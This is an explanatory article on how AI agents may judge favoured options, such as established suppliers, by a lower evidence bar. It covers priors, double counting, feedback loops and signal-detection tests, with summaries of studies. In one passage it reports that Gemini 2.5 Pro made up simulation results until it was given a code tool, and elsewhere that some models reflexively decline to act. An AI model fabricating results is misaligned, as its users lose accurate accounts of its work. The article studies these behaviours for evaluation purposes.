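# When AI agents judge favoured options by a lower bar: how to measure it, when it is justified, and when it entrenches earlier choices

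## What it means to judge favoured options by a lower bar

An AI agent (a language model that works through a task with tools and little supervision) judges favoured options by a lower bar when it requires less evidence for an option because earlier decisions favoured it. Suppose an agent screens weekly supplier bids for a firm that buys packaging, and two bids arrive with the same price and delivery date. The agent accepts the bid from a supplier that has filled forty orders for the firm on the price list alone, but requires references, a quality certificate and a trial batch before going further with the bid from a supplier nobody at the firm has heard of.

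Many human buyers would do the same, and with reason, since forty filled orders are evidence about the forty-first. But if the trial batch costs more than the contract is worth, the new supplier drops out. The firm then never learns how good the new supplier's packaging was, and by next week the old supplier has filled forty-one orders. The same thing can happen wherever an agent chooses repeatedly from similar options, such as job applicants, songs or software libraries. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) already tests supplier choice in language models. It puts 15 of them in charge of a simulated cross-border shop built on real Alibaba.com listings, where the agent buys stock over many days and has to remember which suppliers proved unreliable.

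### The terms

The *prior* is the probability, before anyone looks at the present case, that an option is good. Here it is the chance, before the agent opens the bid, that the old supplier will fill this order well. The agent often has to take the prior from a *base rate*, the share of good cases in the class the option belongs to. If eight in ten suppliers with a clean record at the firm fill their next order well, then eight in ten is a reasonable prior for any one of them. For a new supplier, the agent must first choose a class, such as all first-time bidders or only those with a quality certificate, and the prior may differ a good deal between them.

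An agent that chooses between bids can have two kinds of bar. The *evidence bar* is the least evidence from the present case that makes the agent accept. The *posterior bar* is the lowest probability of being good at which it accepts, after combining that evidence with its prior. An agent can use the same posterior bar for everyone and still have unequal evidence bars. Suppose it signs only when the chance of a good delivery is at least nine in ten. A supplier that starts at eight in ten needs only a little favourable evidence, and a sensible price list may be enough. A supplier that starts at five in ten needs much stronger evidence, and a short formula gives how much stronger. Someone who sees only the paperwork will notice the unequal evidence bars but can't tell whether the posterior bar is the same for both suppliers.

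A *favoured option* is one that the agent or somebody else has previously chosen or rated well. A *newcomer* has little or no record of being chosen or rated. An option with a bad record is in a different position. Three botched orders justify a low prior for a supplier, while a newcomer's prior comes from whatever class the agent puts it in.

*Exposure* is the chance an option gets to be seen, considered or tried. An option can miss that chance before any bar is applied, as when a bid is on page four of a list and the agent reads only to page two. *Entrenchment* is the persistence of an early choice beyond what the quality of the options warrants. A long run alone doesn't show entrenchment, because a supplier may keep a contract for ten years simply because nobody does the job better. Showing entrenchment requires an estimate of how good the rejected options were, which the agent's own files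 are likely to lack.

### Four things that look alike from outside

An agent that waves its old supplier through may be doing any of four things, or several at once.

Judging a favoured option by a lower bar may simply reflect a good prior. If 38 of a supplier's forty orders came on time, that is evidence about the next order, and an agent that ignored it would waste money on checks and turn down good bids. But the prior has to rest on outcomes such as punctual deliveries, because forty past choices of a supplier show only that someone kept choosing it. The prior also has to shift the agent's judgement by the right amount, which language models often get wrong. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave models a base rate while they judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, then compared the shift in their answers with the shift the base rate justified. Base models,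 which have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, shifted too little. Most post-trained models, which developers have turned into assistants, shifted too much. Judging authorship is quite different from judging suppliers, but an agent built on such an assistant could start from an accurate record and still give it too much weight.

Double counting can produce the same easy acceptance. Suppose the agent sets a high prior because of the forty orders, then opens the bid and finds a "preferred vendor" badge, a rating of 4.9 and a warm note from another department's agent. All of these may rest on the same forty orders. If they do, and the agent treats them as fresh evidence, the supplier clears the bar without any new support. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, explain that combining reports with a shared source of error as if they were independent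 overstates the evidence, and that models now face this problem when they retrieve documents, read their own stored memory or pool the views of several agents. Agents can share a source without anyone noticing. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that run on the same model family, or search the same documents, may supply much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to.

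Telling a model to count each source once, to avoid double counting, can overcorrect, because several reports from one source sometimes carry separate information. In such cases, two of the four models that Shao and colleagues tested followed the instruction literally and ended up further from the correct probability than they had been without it. For example, a supplier's forty deliveries and its latest factory inspection concern the same company, but an agent that treated them as one fact would discard information.

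An agent may also prefer an earlier choice because it was its own. An agent that picked the supplier in March, before any deliveries, learned nothing about the supplier by picking it. Psychologists call the human form of this preference choice-supportive bias. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions with two options and then gave a final answer, usually after advice from a supposed second model. Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its mind in about 33% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13% when the answer was visible. The effect did not appear when the experimenters attributed the same answer to another model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) found a similar effect in moral dilemmas, where a position had more influence if the prompt called it the model's own previous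 answer. The effect was large in older models and weaker in newer ones, so a finding from 2024 or 2025 is a poor guide to how strongly a current agent favours its own choices. Where this bias exists, it either lowers the posterior bar for the old supplier or inflates the estimate of its quality, without any evidence from deliveries to justify the change.

An agent that is lenient with its old supplier may be lenient with everyone. A reviewer who finds thin checks in ten renewals can't tell whether the agent is playing favourites without also looking at how it checked ten newcomers' bids. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies yes-or-no judgements, distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a judge tells good cases from bad ones, from *criterion*, how ready the judge is to say yes. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the criterion varies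 between models, that most models are cautious, and that in some the caution is just a preference for the word "No".

An agent's general tendency can therefore be towards either approval or refusal. People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias and found that in English they mostly leaned towards "no", even where "no" meant agreeing. A low approval rate therefore does not rule out favouritism, because an agent may refuse nearly every supplier and still refuse its old ones a little less readily than their records warrant.

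### The loop, link by link

Of these four, only the justified prior involves no error of judgement. It can still keep an early choice from being corrected, through a five-link loop in which what the agent accepts today determines what it knows next month.

1. An earlier choice raises the prior. The firm used the supplier, so the supplier now counts as a known quantity. An agent that keeps no record lacks this link, and one that records only outcomes has it in a weaker form, since a bad delivery then lowers the prior.
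2. The prior lowers the evidence bar. A fixed checklist that every bidder must complete, with no discretion on top, cuts the connection, though at the price of ignoring useful history.
3. The lower bar brings more acceptances. Often it makes no difference at all. If the old supplier's bids are strong enough to clear the newcomer's bar too, the concession goes unused.
4. Acceptances bring more exposure and more record. This link is strong when the agent sees how an option turned out only if it accepted it, a condition known as *one-sided feedback*. It is weak for a song that one agent passes over and a million people play anyway, provided the agent gets to see how it did.
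5. The record raises the prior. Late deliveries break this link, as they should. It also wears out, because after two hundred good orders the next one hardly changes the estimate.

Sociologists call this general pattern the Matthew effect, after Robert Merton's account of how eminent scientists get credit that lesser-known colleagues deserved equally. Agents can create such a feedback loop among themselves. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents saw the running count of earlier recommendations both when choosing which songs to look at and when judging them, and each new recommendation added to the count.

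The loop stops if any link is missing and slows if one is weak. A lower bar is therefore poor evidence of entrenchment until someone has checked the other four links in that case. The check matters even for an agent that knows the base rates very well, because the agent gets feedback only on the options it chooses and so corrects its mistakes unevenly. It can learn from late deliveries that it overrated its old supplier, but if it underrates a newcomer and turns it away, it gets no deliveries from which to learn of the mistake.

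### Where a language model gets its record

A record of earlier choices can reach a language model only through its weights, which training has fixed, or through the text in front of it. The simplest route is the conversation so far. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, inserted a "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to one question (is chess a sport?). In 22 open-weight models, this shifted the answer to a different question about the same thing, even though nobody had asked for consistency. An agent that works through thirty bids in one session is in much the same position by the second bid, because its judgement of the first is already in the conversation.

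Stored memory carries the record across sessions. Software saves past runs, or lessons the model wrote about them, and pastes the relevant ones into later prompts. The system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also adds an instruction to use them as evidence. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents follow a retrieved run closely when the new task resembles the old one, and that errors in that run spread to later tasks once the agent's output is saved to memory. A stored record does not always favour the option the agent chose. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had models write a lesson after a reliable tool failed by chance. With that lesson in memory, models in fresh sessions picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note. Five of the eleven models showed little or no such effect.

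Other people's choices influence an agent through what it reads while working. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), shopping agents were more likely to pick products with higher average ratings, more reviews or an endorsement badge. For a coding agent, the record of earlier choices is the code already in the project. In *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), existing code conflicted with the way the agents write code by default. The agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials, though a written rule could override it. Some of this deference is sound practice, because consistency is valuable in software.

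Training data is the least visible route. Twist, Harman and colleagues tested eight models in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025). The models favoured long-established software libraries over rising alternatives, and used the popular NumPy library for many tasks whose reference solution did not use it. Twist and colleagues name the prevalence of such libraries in public code as one likely cause. The models are old, but training data can still have this effect on any model that learns from what people have already chosen.

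How an agent came to favour an option determines who can intervene. An operator can clear a conversation, edit a memory or hide a rating and then check whether the agent's bar changes, but nobody can in the same way remove what the model learned in training about a library's popularity.

### The order of work

To judge such an agent, evaluators first calculate how much lower a bar the favoured option's record justifies. Without that figure, they can't tell whether the gap between the bars for an old supplier and a new one is too large. They then measure the bars the agent actually uses by giving it the same evidence for favoured options and newcomers. If the bars differ, they also have to decide whether the difference is fair. The calculation can't settle this, because a gap that base rates fully justify may still wrong a job applicant who never had the chance to build a record.

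The next step after studying single verdicts is to study the loop, by establishing whether past decisions determine the evidence for later ones and when an early lead grows or fades. Experiments in which an agent chooses repeatedly can show whether it behaves as models of this loop predict, and logs from real use can show whether exposure has narrowed. Remedies come last because they have drawbacks. Most involve some *exploration*, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it and not only because it looks best now. A firm that gives trial orders to unknown suppliers will receive some bad packaging, so it should first know that it has a loop to break.

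## Working out how much lower a bar a good record justifies

The agent signs only when the chance of a good delivery is at least nine in ten, or odds of 9 to 1. A supplier with a prior of eight in ten starts at odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence in its bid has to multiply those odds by 2.25. A supplier with a prior of five in ten starts at even odds, so the evidence in its bid has to multiply them by nine. The second supplier therefore needs evidence four times as strong to reach the same posterior bar.

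The strength of evidence here means its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often good suppliers produce the evidence as bad ones do. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, you multiply the odds before the evidence by this ratio to get the odds after it. If good suppliers enclose a quality certificate six times as often as bad ones, a certificate multiplies the odds that a supplier is good by six.

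### Deriving the bar

An evaluator can use signal detection theory to calculate how much a good record should lower the bar for accepting an option, then compare that with what an agent does. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) describe such decisions by the base rate, the payoffs for right and wrong answers, and how similar good and bad cases look.

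Let x be a score that combines all the evidence in a bid. Bids from bad suppliers average 0 and bids from good suppliers average d', the sensitivity. Scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. When d' is 1.5, a bad supplier's bid outscores a good supplier's in about one pair in seven. Let p be the prior, and let k be the harm from accepting a bad option divided by the harm from missing a good one.

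1. Accepting is a mistake only if the supplier is bad, and rejecting only if it is good. The agent keeps its expected cost lowest by accepting when the odds that the supplier is good, after it has read the bid, are at least k. With k = 1 the posterior bar is one half, and with k = 9 it is nine in ten.
2. For these two distributions, the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(d'x − d'²/2). It equals 1 at d'/2, halfway between the two averages, and rises with x.
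3. By Bayes' rule, the agent should accept when [p/(1−p)] × e^(d'x − d'²/2) ≥ k.
4. Taking natural logarithms and solving for x gives the evidence bar:

**x ≥ d'/2 + [ln k − ln(p/(1−p))]/d'**

A good prior lowers the bar and costly false acceptances raise it. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters derive the same rule in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (2024), but they set zero at the midpoint between the two groups, so their version has no d'/2. They add that a bar can be best only for a stated aim. The aim here is to minimise expected cost on the present bid, so the formula gives no credit for what the agent might learn by accepting.

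### Two suppliers

Suppose d' is 1.5 and both mistakes are equally bad, so k = 1. The established supplier has a prior of 0.8, and the newcomer's is 0.2 because most first-time bidders at this firm turn out badly.

| | Established supplier | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evidence bar | −0.17 | 1.67 |
| Chance of acceptance if good | 95% | 43% |
| Chance of acceptance if bad | 57% | 5% |

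The established supplier can be accepted with a bid slightly worse than the average bad supplier's, while the newcomer has to beat the average good supplier's bid. Each decision is still the best available on the evidence, and any other pair of bars would produce more mistakes.

The agent is wrong about 15% of the time in both groups, but it makes different mistakes. Among established suppliers, three quarters of its errors are accepting bad suppliers. Among newcomers, three quarters are rejecting good ones, which it may never find out about. An evaluator who compared only the two error rates would miss this difference.

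### How costs, age and better evidence move the bar

If false acceptances do more harm, whether the supplier is established or new, both bars rise by the same amount and the gap between them stays at 1.85. But at k = 9, where the bars are 1.29 and 3.14, the agent accepts 58% of good established suppliers and only 5% of good newcomers. An agent that becomes more cautious about all suppliers can therefore exclude almost all newcomers, even if its view of them hasn't changed.

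The harm from a wrong decision can also differ between suppliers. A trial order of a few boxes limits the damage a bad newcomer can do, which lowers k for that decision. For the newcomer's bar to fall to −0.17, a false acceptance would have to do a sixteenth as much harm as missing a good supplier. Such differences can even outweigh the prior. Maniscalco and colleagues give a case where one answer is twice as likely to be correct but getting the other one right matters three times as much, so the best policy favours the less likely answer.

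A stale record justifies a smaller concession. Suppose there is an even chance that a new owner or a new factory has left the established supplier no better than a newcomer. Its prior is then 0.5, halfway between 0.8 and 0.2, and its bar rises from −0.17 to 0.75.

The length of a record also matters, mostly because it affects how far the next delivery moves the bar. A common rule for estimating a rate starts by assuming that every rate is equally likely. After g good orders out of n, it puts the chance that the next one is good at (g + 1)/(n + 2). Seven good orders out of eight and 31 out of 38 both give 0.8, so both justify a bar of −0.17. One bad delivery then raises the bar to 0.10 for the short record but only to −0.10 for the long one.

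Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models keep track of a belief's weight, meaning the number of new observations it is worth. Nine open-weight models read the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a summary of the counts, and then saw 16 new tosses. The first 64 tosses should have had a weight of 64 in either form. The shifts in the models' estimates implied a weight between 20 and 53 for the sequence and between 9 and 151 for the summary, and the largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, the range narrowed to between 58 and 67. An agent that reads a summary of past deliveries may therefore give a sensible estimate today but respond far too little, or too much, to the next late delivery.

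Better evidence makes the treatment of the two suppliers more similar. With k = 1 and the same priors as before, the effect of d' is as follows.

| d' | Established supplier's bar | Newcomer's bar | Good established suppliers accepted | Good newcomers accepted | Bad established suppliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.52 | 3.02 | over 99% | under 1% | 99% |
| 1.5 | −0.17 | 1.67 | 95% | 43% | 57% |
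| 3.0 | 1.04 | 1.96 | 98% | 85% | 15% |

At every level of d', the newcomer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least four. Sharper evidence reaches that ratio more often when the supplier is good, so fewer cases depend on the prior. At a d' of 0.5, the bid is so uninformative that the agent may as well go by the record alone. An evaluator who finds a wide gap between the bars should therefore check how well the agent reads bids before concluding that it overrates its old suppliers. A trial batch, where the firm can afford one, helps good newcomers much more than good established suppliers, who are already accepted.

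### Counting the record twice

All of this assumes that the agent counts the record only once. Suppose the record raised the established supplier's odds from even to 4 to 1, and the agent then mistakes a reputation score based on the same deliveries for new evidence. It multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1. The bar falls from −0.17 to −1.10, and the share of this supplier's bad bids that pass rises from 57% to 86%.

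Counting the record twice does more damage if the supplier began as an ordinary newcomer with a prior of 0.2. The record must then have multiplied the supplier's odds by 16 to bring it to 0.8, and counting it again would lower the bar to −2.02 and let 98% of bad bids through.

The mistake barely changes overall accuracy. In the milder case, the agent's error rate on established suppliers rises only from 15% to 18%, because most of them are good and it would have accepted them anyway. Nearly all the extra errors are bad bids that it should have stopped, so an evaluator should look at how it handles bad bids.

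Double counting usually starts with ordinary record-keeping, when one logged delivery reaches the agent as a rating, a summary and a quotation from that summary. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, treat each original observation as a root and count it once, however many reports derive from it. They fine-tuned two small models on probability questions, then gave them chains of reports that only repeated earlier ones. The prompt stated how the reports were linked, yet after eight repetitions the models' answers had moved by about one log-odds unit. In the supplier example, that would shift the bar by about 0.7. Further training on matched examples, where the correct answer stayed the same when copies were added, removed about nine tenths of the drift.

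One endorsement can also be a copy of another. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21% of the claims after one news report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. Adding a note that all three came from one wire story did not significantly change phi4's acceptance rate, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. But Gemini accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of a single story. Those two models are from 2024 and 2025. The effect of wording matters for purchasing because departments that repeat the same good opinion of a supplier will rarely use the same words.

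The way software divides a file into records can change how much its content influences a language model. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found that splitting the same content into more records increased its influence on the models they tested by between 10 and 33 percentage points.

If n equally reliable reports overlap only in part, so that their normally distributed errors have correlation r, they are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent reports, a result that Shao and colleagues take from the decision theorists Clemen and Winkler. At a correlation of 0.6, three endorsements are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred are worth less than 1.7. The same applies when a human signs off on the agent's choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats their own judgement and the AI's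 as independent when the two overlap, an error known as correlation neglect. If a manager has read the same 4.9 rating as the agent, their approval adds less than an independent second opinion would.

The more lenient an agent was when it approved a supplier, the weaker that approval is as evidence of quality. Suppose the file shows only that an agent approved the supplier in March and that the supplier has not changed since. If the agent used a bar of −0.17, it would have approved 95% of good suppliers and 57% of bad ones, so the approval multiplies the odds that the supplier is good by only about 1.7. An approval at the newcomer's bar of 1.67 would multiply them by about nine. If the file also contains the bid the agent read in March, the approval adds no further evidence.

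How far current models make these mistakes depends on the model and how much it reasons. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models six reports from two sources and told them fully how much reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both reasoned before answering, combined the reports almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning switched off, counted three copies as about 2.9 independent reports.

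GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, made a different mistake by leaning on the prior and giving the reports only about 28% of their proper weight. An agent that underweighted supplier bids this much, while giving the prior its full weight, would accept over 99% of bad established suppliers and under 1% of good newcomers, even if it counted no delivery twice.

### Giving the record too little weight

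The opposite error is *base-rate neglect*, giving the prior less weight than it deserves. An agent that ignored the supplier records would set the same bar of 0.75 for both suppliers and be wrong on 23% of bids. Accepting every established supplier and rejecting every newcomer, without opening any bids, would be wrong only 20% of the time.

The best-known human evidence of base-rate neglect comes from medicine. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed to solve a problem about breast cancer diagnosis. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found the same neglect, to varying degrees, in many surgeons' answers. It gives the example of a patient with a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone. A scan detects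 85% of such fractures but also gives a false alarm in 25% of patients without one, so a positive result raises the chance of a fracture to only about 15%. Someone who forgets the 5% will think a fracture is far more likely.

*Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* (Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how people respond to base rates in laboratory tasks. When one kind of case is more common, they usually move their criterion in the right direction, but often not far enough. In *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, Kopp gave 48 people 12 problems and found that they relied more on priors in artificial problems, such as drawing balls from an urn, than in the others.

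Language models can make the same error. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024, for its beliefs during two-player poker and compared 1,084 of them with exact calculations. The model gave "trash" hands, the weakest category, a probability of 17%, but the correct figure was 66%. As play went on, it revised its beliefs by three to six times too much, and the size of a revision was almost unrelated to how informative the new evidence was (a correlation of about 0.06). An agent like that would be unreliable about old and new suppliers alike, because its initial belief about a supplier and its response to the bid would both be wrong.

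A warning in the prompt may not help. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a group of judgement biases, including base-rate neglect, and found that prompts meant to reduce these biases lowered accuracy by 4.4%.

Newer models do better on problems of this kind. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable pretrained models revised their probabilities more coherently. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reported that the latest commercial models no longer make earlier models' errors on classic tests of bias, although many of those puzzles may have been in their training data.

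Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, avoided that problem by inventing proteins for models to identify from experiments. The prompt stated the prior and how likely each result was for each kind of protein. Without reasoning, all five models drifted well away from the correct probabilities. Three of them supported reasoning, and they came very close when they used it. One of these, Gemma-4-31B, identified proteins as well as an exact Bayesian program did. In a harder version that needed simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results until it was given a tool for running code, after which it also matched the Bayesian program.

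A purchasing agent that can reason and run code should therefore be able to do the arithmetic in this section. However, Filbry and colleagues' models were given the prior and the likelihoods, while the purchasing agent has to get them from its own files.

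## Measuring whether an AI agent lowers its bar for favoured options

To measure whether an agent lowers its bar for favoured options, an evaluator has to keep the options the same and change only the record that comes with them. The agent's logs aren't enough on their own. If it accepted nine in ten bids from old suppliers and three in ten from new ones, the old suppliers may have sent better bids.

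### The test

1. Assemble bids of known quality, good and bad, ranging from clear cases to close ones. The firm's files, which show outcomes only for accepted bids, won't supply enough of them, so the evaluator will usually have to write some.
2. Give the agent each bid three times, each time in a new conversation: with its own supplier's record, with the record hidden, and with the records reversed, so that a newcomer's bid arrives with forty orders behind it and an old supplier's bid with none. The reversal matters because a bid can contain other clues to who sent it, such as a familiar layout.
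3. For each record, count how many good bids the agent accepts (hits) and how many bad ones (false alarms).
4. Turn the counts into sensitivity and criterion, and compare the change in criterion with the change that the prior warrants.

The formulas for the last step use z, which converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, and a rate of 98% has a z of 2.05.

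**d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

**c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]**

A positive c means the agent is reluctant to accept, and a negative c means it accepts readily. The value of c equals the evidence bar from the previous section minus d'/2, because c is measured from the midpoint between the average bad bid and the average good one.

Suppose the evaluator has 400 good bids and 400 bad ones. The established supplier's record justifies a prior of 0.8 and the newcomer's a prior of 0.2. When the record is hidden, the prompt says that half of all bids turn out well. The agent's decisions might look like this:

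| Record in the prompt | Good bids accepted | Bad bids accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established supplier | 392 of 400 | 288 of 400 | 1.47 | −1.32 |
| Hidden | 308 of 400 | 92 of 400 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Newcomer | 172 of 400 | 20 of 400 | 1.47 | 0.91 |

In the first row, the hit rate is 0.98 (z = 2.05) and the false-alarm rate is 0.72 (z = 0.58). The difference between the two z-scores is 1.47, and minus half their sum is −1.32.

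Sensitivity is almost the same in all three rows, so the record didn't make the agent better or worse at reading bids, but the criterion moved. Raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, which warrants lowering c by ln 4 divided by d', or 0.94. The agent's criterion fell by 1.32, about 1.4 times the warranted amount. For the newcomer it rose by 0.91, which is about right.

This agent is therefore too lenient with its old supplier but not too hard on new ones. An evaluator who compared only the established supplier and the newcomer would find a gap of 2.23 where 1.89 was warranted, but couldn't tell whether the agent was too lenient with one or too hard on the other. The comparison also doesn't require knowing k, the weight the agent gives to one kind of mistake relative to the other, because k cancels out if it is the same for both suppliers.

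The test doesn't show why the agent was too lenient. It may have put the old supplier's prior at 87% instead of 80%. It may have used the right prior but accepted that supplier's bids if they had at least a 37% chance of being good, while requiring 50% from other suppliers. Or it may have interpreted vague details in the bid more favourably. All three produce the same c. Asking the agent for a probability with each decision can help to tell them apart.

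Small samples make this measurement imprecise. With 400 good and 400 bad bids, the change in c for the established supplier has a standard error of about 0.09, so an excess of 0.38 is hard to attribute to chance. With 100 of each, the standard error would be about 0.19, and the same excess would be barely distinguishable from chance.

If the agent accepts all 400 good bids, z is infinite. The usual correction, which Laubrock also applied, keeps z finite by adding 0.5 to the number of bids accepted and 1 to the total number of bids. But if an agent already accepts nearly every bid, a lower bar can barely raise its acceptance rate, so the evaluator needs harder bids.

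### Grading the evidence

If evaluators label bids only as good or bad, the criterion they measure depends on which bids they chose. If most of the bad bids are nearly good enough, any agent will look lenient. Dong and colleagues avoided this in FLIPACT, a test of whether models know when to act, by using a rule to calculate the strength of the evidence in every case.

Each FLIPACT question describes a physical situation and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. The situation's state is a whole number, with zero as the goal, and the tool moves the state by one to three steps. The evidence score is how many steps closer to the goal the tool brings the state. For example, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The right answer is yes whenever the score is above zero, so the correct boundary between yes and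 no is the same for every model.

Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models these questions and plotted each model's share of yes answers against the score. The slope of the curve gives sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses one half gives the criterion. Accuracy alone does not separate the two. In When2Call, another test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases.

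Within a family of models, sensitivity in FLIPACT generally rose with size, and it predicted sensitivity on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion was much less predictable. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. A model's criterion in FLIPACT also had almost no correlation with its criterion in three of the four other tests. An evaluator therefore has to measure an agent's bar on the agent's own task instead of relying on a benchmark.

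The evaluator can do that by drawing one curve for each record. If the record acts as a prior, it should move the curve sideways without changing its slope. If the bids are graded by the natural logarithm of their likelihood ratio, the curves for priors of 0.8 and 0.2 should be ln 16, or about 2.77, apart.

The FLIPACT results are also a reason to look at the raw acceptance rates before trusting a fitted curve. The models responded to whether the evidence was favourable but hardly to how favourable it was, and none said yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could determine well, nine said yes less than half the time at every score, so their crossing points were extrapolated. A purchasing agent of this kind might accept 90% of an old supplier's good bids and 40% of a newcomer's, however strong the newcomer's bids were, so the newcomer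 could not make up for a missing record by sending better evidence.

Reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?" distinguish caution from a bias towards answering "No". Of 16 models tested this way, four were close to neutral once this bias was removed, and the other 12 remained cautious. In a supplier test, the evaluator should likewise ask "Should the firm reject this bid?" in half the cases.

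Dong and colleagues also showed that the criterion can move while sensitivity stays much the same. While a model was answering, they steered it by adding a pattern taken from its own internal activity when it says yes or no. On When2Call, this made Mistral-Small-24B call the tool in 55% of cases, up from 37%, and moved its criterion c from +0.39 to −0.13. But steering did not work reliably across models. Of the 16 tested, 11 moved significantly towards acting, and only four of those 11 also passed both control tests.

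Training worked more consistently. Four models learned to imitate steered copies of themselves, and all became more ready to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. Their criteria shifted in the same direction on six outside tests. Accuracy rose where a model was initially too cautious, and mostly stayed level or fell where it was too lenient.

None of the tools in FLIPACT has a record, so these results concern a model's general readiness to act. Such steering would probably lower the bar for both old and new suppliers, leaving much of the gap between the two bars.

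### How far a stated base rate moves a model

Laubrock's authorship test did vary the prior, by telling the models in the prompt that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, the same factor that separates the newcomer from the established supplier. In response to this change, an ideal judge who took the stated share as its prior would raise the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text.

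The six base models moved by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% as far as the ideal judge. Five of the six post-trained models moved by 3.67 to 10.93, or 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as it did. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, moved by only 1.21, about the same as its base model.

Wording made a large difference. The sentence originally named the share of AI texts first. When Laubrock put the human share first, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B and from 5.39 to 4.37 in OLMo 2. Both were still above 2.77. An evaluator should try both wordings of a fact given to a purchasing agent, such as "32 of 40 orders arrived on time" and "8 of 40 orders arrived late", which give the same information.

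Laubrock treats the benchmark as a reference point, not a norm that every sensible judge must meet. In a changing environment, it can be right to give a stated rate less weight, as when a buyer has an out-of-date supplier record. The comparison also assumes that the difference between a model's log-probabilities for the two answers represents its log-odds.

Those log-odds are also hard to interpret because post-trained models gave more extreme values in general, in response to the texts as well as the base rate. A model that doubled all its log-odds would seem to overweight the base rate, yet it would give the same yes-or-no answers as before. Laubrock therefore also divided each shift by the spread of the model's scores among texts of the same kind. On that measure, the shift was 0.9 to 3.3 units in the base models and 2.0 to 5.3 in the post-trained ones. It grew with post-training in five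 of the six families. With the second wording, it grew in Gemma 3 4B but not in OLMo 2.

Even a shift of 5.3 units may not be excessive. In these units the warranted shift is 2.77 divided by d', a measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of text, and many of the models could barely tell them apart. At a d' of 0.5, the warranted shift would be 5.5. The evidence that assistants overreact to a base rate is therefore stronger for an agent that reports probabilities than for one that only accepts or rejects.

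The experiment also tested the supplier test's assumption that a base rate shifts the criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d'). Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted c in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer, so c could not shift. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. We should therefore expect a small difference in d' between two supplier records, but a large one would mean that the record affects how well the agent reads the bid.

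Details of the prompt also moved the criterion. Adding a sentence about the base rate changed c by 0.42 on average, and swapping the order of the two possible answers changed it by 0.78. Both changes are larger than the excess of 0.38 in the supplier example. The prompt with the hidden record should therefore contain a sentence of the same form as the one in the other prompts, and the order of "accept" and "reject" should alternate.

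### When the record is the agent's own earlier verdict

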